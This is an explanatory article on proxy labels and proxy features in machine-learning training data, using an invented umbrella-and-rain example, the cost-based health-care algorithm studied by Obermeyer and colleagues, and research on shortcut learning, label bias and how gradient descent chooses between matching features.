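# Proxy labels and proxy features in training data

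## What proxy labels and proxy features are

In machine learning, a proxy is something a dataset contains in place of the property that a model's designer cares about. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may have only their bills on file, and so train a model to predict bills. A collection of street photographs may include no weather readings but show open umbrellas, which a model can use as a sign of rain. Designers use proxies because the property is too expensive to measure or because nobody recorded it at the time, and the substitution often does little harm. But when the proxy no longer matches the property, a model that passed the usual tests can give many wrong answers.

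Most of the models discussed here learn from labelled examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a feature as an input variable and a label as the "answer" part of an example. For a model that values houses, the number of bedrooms and the age of the house are features, and the price is the label. A training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The labels are the only information about the designer's purpose that the program uses.

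When the input is a photograph, the model receives a grid of pixels, and a feature is any pattern it can extract from them, such as an umbrella or the shine of a wet pavement. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that engineers once coded such features by hand, so they had to state which ones they thought were relevant. Modern models learn their features from the training examples, and those features may differ from the ones an engineer would have picked.

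Developers usually test a model by shuffling the examples and holding some back from training. Because the training and test sets come from the same data, any pattern in the training set, even an accidental one, also appears in the test set. Google's definition of machine learning includes the assumption that new data is "drawn from the same distribution" as the training data. This assumption often fails when the model is put to use. A difference between the training data and the data the model later receives is called distribution shift.

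### Direct labels and proxy labels

The target property is what the designer wants the model to detect or predict, such as whether it is raining. A direct label is a recorded value of that property. A proxy label is a recorded value of something correlated with the property, which the designer uses as the training answer instead of a direct label.

Google's *Datasets*, a page of the company's machine-learning course, explains the difference between direct and proxy labels with a model that predicts who owns a bicycle. A column headed "bicycle owner" would supply direct labels. A list of subscribers to a magazine called *Bicycle Bizarre* would supply proxy labels, since a subscriber probably owns a bicycle but might not. The course considers "recently bought a bicycle" a relatively good proxy label, even though some people buy bicycles as presents. It recommends using direct labels when the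 dataset has them, because a model trained on proxy labels can be only as useful as the connection between the proxy and the property it stands for.

Some proxy labels are easy to overlook because people call them by the name of the property they stand in for. For example, a spreadsheet column that records whether patients were diagnosed with condition X might well be headed "condition X". *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) treats "diagnosed with condition X" as a biased proxy for "has condition X" when the process of diagnosis varies between groups of patients.

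The entry for proxy labels in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a dataset that has photographs but no rain data, where pictures of people with umbrellas could serve as the label for "is it raining?". The entry says this is "possibly" a good label, but notes that people in some cultures may carry umbrellas against the sun more than against the rain. The concern is realistic, since 47.4% of respondents used a parasol in a survey of 1,100 people in Japan, which Nippon.com reported in *Men in Japan Turning to Parasols to Survive the Summer Heat*.

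### The rain example in numbers

Suppose a designer has 1,000 photographs from each of two cities, and rain gauge readings that establish whether it was raining in each photograph. People in city A carry umbrellas for rain, but many people in city B carry parasols, which look like umbrellas. All counts in this example are invented.

| | City A, umbrella | City A, no umbrella | City B, umbrella | City B, no umbrella |
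|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 270 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Dry | 35 | 665 | 360 | 540 |

In city A, the presence or absence of an umbrella matches the weather in 93.5% of the photographs (270 rainy and 665 dry). The other 65 are conflict cases, which are examples where the proxy and the target property don't match. City B has 370 conflict cases, and agreement there falls to 63%. The share of umbrella photographs that show rain is 88.5% in city A (270 of 305) and 20% in city B (90 of 450).

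City B has less rain than city A (10% of photographs, compared with 30%) and more umbrellas on dry days (40%, compared with 5%). If only the rain had changed, agreement would have been 94.5%, slightly better than in city A, although an umbrella would have meant rain only two times in three. The increase in dry-day parasols therefore accounts for the whole fall in agreement. It also makes equating umbrellas with rain less accurate than ignoring them, since a model that answered "dry" for every photograph from city B would be right 90% of the time.

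City A can also come to resemble city B while the model is still used in city A. The South China Morning Post's *Japanese men drop gender norms to pick up parasols amid record heatwave* (2025) describes an online survey in which nearly half of the men used parasols that summer, many for the first time.

### A wrong label and a wrong feature

When a model is trained to detect rain in pictures, umbrellas can stand in for rain in two ways. They are a proxy label if the designer had no rain gauge and recorded umbrellas as the answer, which puts the fault in the training labels. They are a proxy feature if the labels came from a gauge and are correct, but the model learned to base its answer on the umbrellas in the picture.

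Two more terms describe the wrong-feature fault. The intended feature is the part of the input the designer wants the model to base its answer on, here the visible signs of rain, such as streaks and wet paving. A proxy feature is a part of the input that correlates with the target property in the training data, though one can occur without the other.

The table below pairs each of the two possible label columns with each of two possible models. For simplicity, one model detects umbrellas and the other detects rain, both without error.

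| | Model relies on umbrellas | Model relies on signs of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels record umbrellas | Matches the labels: 100% in A, 100% in B. Right about rain: 93.5% in A, 63% in B | Matches the labels: 93.5% in A, 63% in B. Right about rain: 100% in both |
| Labels record the rain gauge | Matches the labels: 93.5% in A, 63% in B. Right about rain: the same | Matches the labels and right about rain: 100% in both |

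When the labels record umbrellas instead of rain, the test ranks the two models backwards. The umbrella detector gets a perfect score, and the model that is always right about rain appears to make 65 mistakes per thousand photographs. If the test moves to city B and the new photographs are labeled the same way, the correct model's score drops to 63%, while the umbrella detector's stays perfect. Comparing the labels with gauge readings reveals the fault in either city, and using the readings as labels fixes it. Adding another million photographs with umbrella labels would only make the model more reliable at detecting umbrellas.

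When the labels are gauge readings, the umbrella-based model scores 93.5% on held-back photographs from city A. The designer cannot tell from the score alone that every error is a conflict case, but a test in city B shows the problem at once. New labels would not help, because the old ones are already correct. The designer needs training data with more conflict cases, such as dry streets full of parasols, or a training method that gives more weight to the few existing cases.

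Correcting the labels may not stop a model from relying on the wrong feature. Suppose a designer replaces the umbrella labels with gauge readings and retrains on city A. The new model may also rely on umbrellas, because they still match the weather in 93.5% of the photographs and may be easier to detect in the pixels than drizzle.

Both faults occur outside toy examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

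*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) illustrates the wrong-label fault with models that forecast crime from arrest records. Consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little to do with offending, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record under heavy policing. A model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for this person, but if the prediction is read as a forecast of offending, it wrongly ranks them as the higher risk. In a simulation, adding the neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrest, but it made predictions of offending worse when the link between neighbourhood and offending was weak. The offending had to be simulated because nobody observes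 it directly, so the result shows that a better fit to a proxy label can be a worse fit to the property it stands for, but not how often this happens.

### When a proxy does no harm

A proxy feature is harmless if its link to the target property holds wherever people use the model. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, and changing the tide would not change how bright the night is, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But the correlation is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Similarly, the umbrella detector will stay right 93.5% of the time in city A as long as the weather and people's habits there stay the same. Studying the training photographs can't establish how long that will be, or whether someone will use the model in city B.

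The effect of errors in a proxy label depends on whether they are related to the model's inputs. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) examines this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. If the errors are unrelated to the inputs, the estimates are unbiased and approach the right values with enough data. If the errors are related to the inputs, the predictions are systematically off. Consistent with this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues find that when the proxy and the property differ only by independent random noise, more input information generally helps predict the property too.

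Parasols cause the harmful kind of label error because people in city B use them in strong sunshine, which is visible in the photograph. A model trained on umbrella labels from city B could therefore learn that bright light is a sign of rain. If people put up parasols at random, the labels would be noisy but not systematically biased.

### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Most of the research literature uses other terms for proxy features. Geirhos and colleagues call them shortcut features, which help a model on test data that resemble the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions no longer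 matched. At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on similar images could not have shown which rule the network used.

"Spurious correlation" is the older term, and its meaning is less fixed. In statistics it means a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers that use the idea and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers, the largest group, the problem was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, and in 104 it was that the correlation is irrelevant to the task (a paper could count under several headings). Which correlations count as spurious thus depends heavily on what the designer wants and where the model will be used.

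Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, offer a formal version. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part and require two conditions, which in terms of probabilities for the target *y* come to this:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

$$P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

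The vertical bar means "given". During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it does not. On this account, shortcut learning means relying on the spurious part.

The definition leaves out some proxy features. In the stars and moons example, the network relied on position even though shape alone determines the answer. Position therefore added no information during training and fails the first condition. The second condition is also strict, because a feature can mislead a model badly long before it becomes useless. In city B, the chance of rain is 20% with an umbrella in view and 1.8% without one, so the umbrella might still help when a photograph is murky.

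Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, avoid the first difficulty by examining the trained model's behaviour. They take pairs of examples that differ in one feature and agree in another, and compare which feature causes the model to make more wrong distinctions. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut then depends on the particular model, which seems right for questions about reliance, although the correlation itself is a property of the data. *UNMASK* (2026) makes the same distinction for text classifiers, noting that a dataset may contain many attributes that are spuriously correlated with the label and that the model may exploit only some of them.

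Research on fairness uses "proxy" in another sense, for a feature that reveals a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. Google has a separate glossary entry for this sense, with postal code as the example. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) explains that deleting the sensitive column does not prevent discrimination, because a model can infer gender from browsing history and race from a zip code. In this sense, the feature stands in for a fact about the person, whether or not the model is supposed to predict that fact. A postal code in a lending model can be a proxy in both senses, for the borrower's race and for their ability to repay.

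## Choosing the label a model is trained on

A designer who lacks direct labels has to pick a proxy from data that already exist. A careful designer first writes down the target property, then lists the variables that could serve as the label, works out what else changes each of them, and compares them on cases where the property itself is available. Finally, the designer records the choice so that later users know what the model predicts. The most closely studied example comes from health care, where researchers obtained a commercial algorithm's scores and the data needed to check them.

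### A health-care algorithm trained on cost

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to score patients, on the assumption that the sickest will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most typical of these tools at a large academic hospital.

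The software predicts a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims. The claims data cover age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. This hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th. The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015, and could link them to medical records.

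They measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A count of diagnoses misses illness in people who don't see a doctor, so it understates the gap if Black patients have more undiagnosed illness. The researchers therefore also looked at blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia, and on all of these Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score.

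Yet the software predicted cost, its training label, well. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, while those in the top 5% of scores cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. A developer who checked the scores against the label would have found almost nothing wrong. The disparity arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, but their data do not show how much each contributes.

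To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a selection without the disparity, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An invented example shows why a more accurate model would not have helped. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year per unit of illness on patients in one group and $800 on equally ill patients in another. A model predicts this spending perfectly, and the hospital admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $9,000. Patients in the first group qualify at 9 units of illness, while patients in the second need 11.25, so they must be 25% sicker to get in. Moving the cut-off doesn't change that percentage, which depends only on the ratio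 of the two spending rates (1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25).

### Stating the property and listing candidates

Cost seems a less obvious label once someone writes down what the programme is for. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) borrow a diagram for this from programme evaluation. It links an organisation's resources and activities to its goals. A care management programme might aim for lower spending, fewer emergencies or better control of chronic disease. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive care, and they increase spending on primary care and home help.

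Each goal suggests a different label. Total cost suits a programme meant to save money. The cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, which the researchers call avoidable cost, suits one meant to prevent crises. The number of active chronic conditions suits one meant to manage disease. The manufacturer's choice was normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

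A written statement can also show that a label is too broad. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes an algorithm that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccurate claims as a proxy. That label also covered people who had made honest mistakes.

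The wording of the property determines which label counts as direct. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and doctors use the grade to help decide on surgery or physiotherapy. According to *On the Hazards of Proxies II*, a blog post on prediction models, Black patients and patients with less income or education report more pain than others at every grade. The post suggests this may be because the scale dates from the 1950s and its developers studied white British men.

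If the property is pain, the radiologist's grade is a proxy and the patient's report is close to a direct label. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), trained their model on patients' reported knee pain instead of radiologists' grades. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite this work and the hospital study as evidence that training on the true label can reduce racial inequities and improve performance. The hospital researchers preferred a clinical measure to a billing record, but Pierson and colleagues replaced a clinical measure with the patient's account. A surgeon who wants to know how worn the joint is might still prefer the grade, because pain has other causes.

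### Working out what else changes a label

A stroke appears in medical records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor tests for it and diagnoses it. *On the Hazards of Proxies II* retells a case from Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), who trained a model on about 200,000 emergency-room visits to predict a stroke diagnosis within the week. The strongest predictors included earlier strokes and heart disease, as expected, but also accidental injuries, colonoscopies and sinusitis, none of which is a known cause of stroke. People who see doctors often are more likely to have a colonoscopy on file and to have any stroke recorded, so the label mixed stroke with the habit of seeking care. The question of what else a label measures also arises when human preferences are used as a label for quality.

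Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, offer a formal criterion for when such influences bias a label. Call the target property *Y*, the proxy label *Yᵢ* and the person's group *A*. Spending is downstream of illness, because illness causes spending. A downstream label is unbiased if, among people with the same value of the property, the label does not depend on the group:

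$$Y_i \perp A \mid Y$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Spending fails this condition, since equally ill Black and white patients cost different amounts. A label can also be upstream of the property. For example, a designer could use high blood pressure this year as the label for a stroke in the next ten. The condition is then reversed, so that among people with the same blood pressure, the risk of stroke must not depend on the group:

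$$Y \perp A \mid Y_i$$

Whether the label is upstream or downstream of the property matters when a designer uses the proxy to check whether a model treats groups alike. Mhasawade and colleagues check for sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. If a downstream label is unbiased, a gap between groups on the label proves there is also one on the property. Finding no gap on the label doesn't rule out a gap on the property, because noise in the label can hide it. If an upstream label is unbiased, finding no gap on the label guarantees there is none on the property, but a gap on the label doesn't necessarily mean there is one on the property. A biased label supports neither inference without further assumptions.

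They confirmed the pattern in simulated data, where the true outcome was available. A model trained on a biased label passed the check on that label but failed it on the true outcome. Checking against unbiased labels also revealed the failure, although the gap was smaller with the noisier of two such labels. Outside a simulation, the method needs at least one label that the designer has good reason to think is unbiased. They say it is an open question how to spot a biased label without one.

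### Comparing labels on the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare labels because they had both costs and health records. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on the one-third of the data they had held back. The table shows what share of each total the top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

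| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and the researchers describe overall performance as similar, but the patients the chronic-conditions model ranked highest had 41% more active conditions than those the cost model ranked highest. The racial make-up of the group changed far more, with the Black share almost doubling to 26.7%. That is still well below the 46.5% in the simulated selection, partly because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model must predict from the previous year's claims.

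The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The new label was still in development when the article appeared, so this result from a retrained model does not show that anyone's care changed.

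Review by doctors had much less effect on the share of Black patients enrolled. Doctors saw extra information about the patients the software referred to them, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

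### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong outcome

Often nobody can measure the property on even a few cases, as with success in a career. Psychologists have long had this problem with depression and other conditions that they cannot observe directly. They call what they want to measure a construct, and a measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures that construct. Coston cites Jacobs and Wallach (2021) among the researchers who have applied the idea to algorithms. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer systems often assess unobservable constructs through observable stand-ins, and that mismatches between the two cause many of the harms that people discuss as fairness problems.

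Discriminant validity, one part of construct validity, requires that a measure not capture something else instead. A depression questionnaire lacks it if the answers predict anxiety just as well. Coston turns this requirement into a statistical test for models that give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst names one or more permissible outcomes, each a reasonable proxy for the property being measured, and an impermissible outcome that the model should not predict, such as an applicant's race. Some correlation with the impermissible outcome is acceptable, as long as the model predicts it less well than the permissible ones.

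The null hypothesis, which the data must overturn for the model to pass, is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as some permissible outcome. In terms of expected loss *L*, where a lower value means better prediction:

$$H_0:\ E[L_{\text{impermissible}}] \leq E[L_j]\ \text{ for at least one permissible outcome } j$$

The analyst first uses data set aside for this step to fit a separate curve for each outcome, which converts the model's scores into probabilities of that outcome (Platt scaling). The analyst then calculates every person's loss on each outcome. If there is one permissible outcome, the analyst uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired values, to check whether losses on the impermissible outcome are reliably higher. If there are several, the analyst ranks each person's losses across the outcomes and checks whether the impermissible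 outcome's average rank is worse than random shuffling would produce. Passing is evidence of discriminant validity, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried the procedure on a model that predicts whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median, using an admission test score and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, which Coston trained with a method meant to remove information about race, also failed.

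The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After scaling, a model that gave everyone the same score would assign everyone a 93% chance of being white, for an average log loss of 0.25. On first-year grades, which split evenly, it would assign everyone 50%, for an average log loss of 0.69. Race would therefore seem better predicted even though the model had no information about it. Coston suggests that the scaling recovers hidden information about race from the second model's scores, but the imbalance alone could produce the same failure.

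The first model's AUC is a better sign of trouble. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and a useless model has an AUC of 0.5 however unbalanced the outcome is. The law-school model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades.

The version for several outcomes is also less strict than its stated hypothesis. If the impermissible outcome ranked third of four for every student, its average rank of 3 would be worse than the 2.5 expected by chance. The model would then pass even though it predicts one permissible outcome less well than the impermissible one.

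Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The score clearly failed when the impermissible outcome was being under 25, and narrowly failed when it was being Black, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Passing would not have shown that the score predicted crime, since re-arrest may be a poor proxy for crime even if a model predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race. Coston therefore treats the test as one check among several, and recommends that developers reconsider their choice of label if a model keeps failing.

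### How features make a biased label worse

The harm from a biased label also depends on which features the model receives. In the invented hospital, suppose the two groups are equally common at every level of illness. A model that receives only the level of illness will predict the average cost of $900 per unit, so both groups will reach the $9,000 cut-off at 10 units. Adding group membership makes the model perfectly accurate about cost, but it makes the selection of sick patients worse, because one group now reaches the cut-off at 9 units and the other at 11.25.

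Mhasawade and colleagues found this effect in a synthetic copy of the hospital data, which the original researchers had released. When their model left out race, Black and white patients with the same score had different costs. Adding race closed this cost gap at the referral threshold, which might have made the model look fairer, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out a general condition for when to leave a feature out. Let *Y* be the property, *Y′* the proxy label, *Z* the extra feature and *X* the other features. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, dropping *Z* reduces the squared error on the property whenever

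$$\operatorname{sign}\big(E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)]\big) = -\operatorname{sign}\big(E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]\big)$$

Dropping *Z* helps if, with the other features held fixed, *Z* goes up with the label and down with the property, or the reverse. In that case, the model uses *Z* to move its predictions the wrong way. Dropping *Z* also helps if it has no remaining link to the property, as with group membership in the invented hospital. The condition does not cover every harmful feature, but it contradicts the common advice to include every available feature, which they call the "kitchen sink" approach.

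A designer can calculate the label's half of the condition from the data, but must make an assumption about the property's half when nobody observes the property, as with offending. The researchers tried a range of assumptions on 25,918 real felony arrests in one US county. They compared a model that predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests with one that also knew whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. Leaving out the area improved predictions of the simulated offending if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while including it helped if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest records alone cannot establish which is true of the county.

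The health data allowed a firmer test because they recorded illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one using all 150 inputs and one using only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more people who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients. A designer who has only cost as a label can therefore still reduce the damage by withholding past costs and demographic details from the model.

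The harm also depends on how clearly the remaining features reveal a person's group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven well-known datasets in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*. In the training data, they changed some of a disadvantaged group's correct positive labels to negative. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data and compared how often the models correctly classified positive cases in each group. They also trained a separate model to predict a person's group from the other features and recorded its AUC.

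In a set of chest X-rays, a model could identify the patient's sex almost perfectly (AUC 0.998). Changing a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative widened the gap in recognition between men and women from 1 to 9 percentage points, and changing all of them widened it to 48. In Folktables, a set of employment records, the features predicted ethnicity much less well (AUC 0.68), and the gap rose only from 5 to 9 points when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was wrong. When the features don't reveal the group, a model cannot confine the false pattern to that group, so the errors are spread more evenly across groups. Removing the most revealing features weakened the effect of the wrong labels.

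Ceccon and colleagues also argue that when a fifth of the positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. Leaving the group out produced a smaller gap in six of their eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation. The finding is therefore at most a warning against collecting more data on a group without checking the labels.

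### When a cheap proxy label is good enough

A proxy label can be better than a direct one even when direct labels are available. For example, spending can serve as a proxy for illness. Insurers already record it accurately for every patient, but illness has no single precise measure, and a direct label based on one doctor's hurried judgement could be very noisy.

Quantity can make up for random error. Suppose a designer has $20,000 to estimate the average severity of a disease in some group. An examination costs $200 and gives the true severity, which varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10. Reading a patient's file costs $2, but the file adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20. The money buys 100 examinations or 10,000 files, and the typical errors of the two estimates are

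$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100}} = 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2}}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} \approx 0.22$$

The files give a much smaller error. But if doctors also understate severity by 2 points in this group's files, the error stays near 2 points however many files the designer reads. In this example, the examinations become the better purchase once the systematic error reaches about 1 point. The argument for quantity therefore holds when the errors are mostly random and unrelated to the group or the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true label for a small subset of people, even if the subset is too small to train on, because it shows which features help. Statisticians can also use such a sample to correct estimates based on the proxy.

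A proxy label can also be available sooner. Training a model to predict strokes over the next ten years would require ten years of follow-up, while blood pressure is available today. Medical researchers also use early measurements to judge treatments, and call them surrogate outcomes. Mhasawade and colleagues explain that a surrogate is valid only if, once you know its value, knowing the treatment as well would not help you predict the long-term outcome. This condition can fail when the treatment also affects the outcome by another route, or when an unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Some researchers combine several surrogates to reduce the risk. The corresponding requirement for a training label is the upstream condition above. If two groups with the same blood pressure have different rates of stroke, the early label will favour one of them, and the designer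 may not find out for years.

### Recording the choice

A useful record includes a description of the property in words, the labels the designer rejected, and what else is likely to change the chosen label. For the hospital algorithm, a note that the score predicts spending, which depends on access to care, would have warned a buyer who wanted to find the sickest patients.

Ceccon and colleagues propose adding numbers in what they call a data bias profile. They had the EU's AI Act in mind, whose rules for high-risk systems call for efforts to detect bias but do not specify how. The profile has three measures:

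- the difference between the two groups' shares of the dataset;
- the AUC of a model that guesses the group from the other features;
- the separation difference, which compares how well a model tells positive from negative cases in each group and across the two groups.

The last of these is meant to detect biased labels, on the reasoning that wrong labels make a group's cases harder to separate. The designer can calculate all three without outside data.

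That convenience limits what the separation difference can detect. In the invented hospital, the model predicts spending perfectly in both groups, so it separates patients above $9,000 from those below without error. The separation difference is therefore zero, even though patients in the second group must be 25% sicker to qualify. A designer could discover this disparity only by measuring illness separately, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests.

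## Predicting which of two matching features a model will learn

Correct labels don't determine which feature a model will use. Suppose a designer labels every photograph from a rain gauge reading, but the people in the photographs have umbrellas up whenever it is raining and never when it is dry. A model that detects umbrellas and one that detects wet paving will give the same answer on every training example and have the same loss. Which one the designer gets depends on how the training program works and on how the two features appear in the pixels.

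### A model with two inputs

The smallest version of this problem can be worked out by hand. Let the label *y* be +1 for rain and −1 for dry. The intended feature *c* and the proxy feature *s* both equal *y* in every training example, but the model receives the proxy on a larger scale, as 3*s*, much as an umbrella takes up more of a photograph than drizzle does. The model is a logistic regression. It computes a score

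$$f = w_1 \cdot 3s + w_2 \cdot c$$

and answers "rain" if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent then changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), and a learning rate η, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta(w_1, w_2) = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{yf}}\,(3sy,\ cy) = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{yf}}\,(3,\ 1)$$

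because *sy* and *cy* are both 1 throughout the training data. Every step therefore adds three times as much to the proxy's weight as to the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are (0.15, 0.05) after one step and about (0.263, 0.088) after two, and the ratio stays at 3 to 1 however long training lasts.

A dry street with an umbrella is a conflict case, with *s* = 1 and *c* = −1. If the weights are (3*k*, *k*), the proxy contributes 9*k* to the score and the intended feature contributes −*k*, so the total is 8*k* and the model answers "rain". The scale affects the proxy's contribution twice, because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and the weight then multiplies that input. Even a scale of 1.1 would give contributions of 1.21*k* and −*k*, so the model would still follow the proxy in every conflict case.

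The designer cannot detect this from the training loss, because weights of (0, 10*k*), which ignore the proxy entirely, produce exactly the same scores on the training data. If the inputs were columns in a spreadsheet, the designer could divide the first by 3 so that both features received equal weight, but a photograph has no separate column for umbrellas. Gradient descent favours the proxy here because it is the larger input. If the intended feature had been larger by the same factor, gradient descent would have favoured it by 9 to 1.

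### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separate two reasons a model might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training label. Availability is how easily a given model can extract the feature from the input. In the example above, both features predicted the label perfectly, but the proxy was more available.

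To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data. For each example they drew two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the proxy, from bell curves centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

$$\rho_i = P\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

Moving the centres further from zero raises it, and centres 1.28 standard deviations from zero give 90%. They then spread each hidden number over 100 inputs and added the two results together. They could make a feature more available by amplifying it (multiplying its part of the input by a constant) or less available by nesting it (passing it through random nonlinear layers that a model has to undo).

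Using a proxy is sometimes justified, because it may contain information that the intended feature lacks. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on the proxy and subtracted this from the trained model's reliance. They call the difference shortcut bias. They measured it on 900 test points covering a grid of feature combinations, including many conflict cases.

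The intended feature had a predictivity of 90% throughout. When the proxy was equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever feature was more available. They relied too much on a less predictive proxy when it was amplified enough, for example when its predictivity was 85% and its amplification was 64 times that of the intended feature. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear hidden units.

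Linear networks showed little bias, which is consistent with the 9-to-1 result because the data differ. In the two-input example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the labels equally well, and the scale of the inputs determines which pair training reaches. In the artificial data, the classes overlap, so a single combination of features has the lowest loss. A linear model that trains for long enough will find that combination whatever the scale of the inputs, by giving the larger input a smaller weight.

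Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but they use a measure that cannot detect bias in any linear network. In their approximation, a linear network learns a single function that weights equally predictive features by the squares of their amplifications, so amplifications of 3 and 1 again give weights of 9 to 1. The measure holds that function fixed while varying the amplification, so the difference is always zero.

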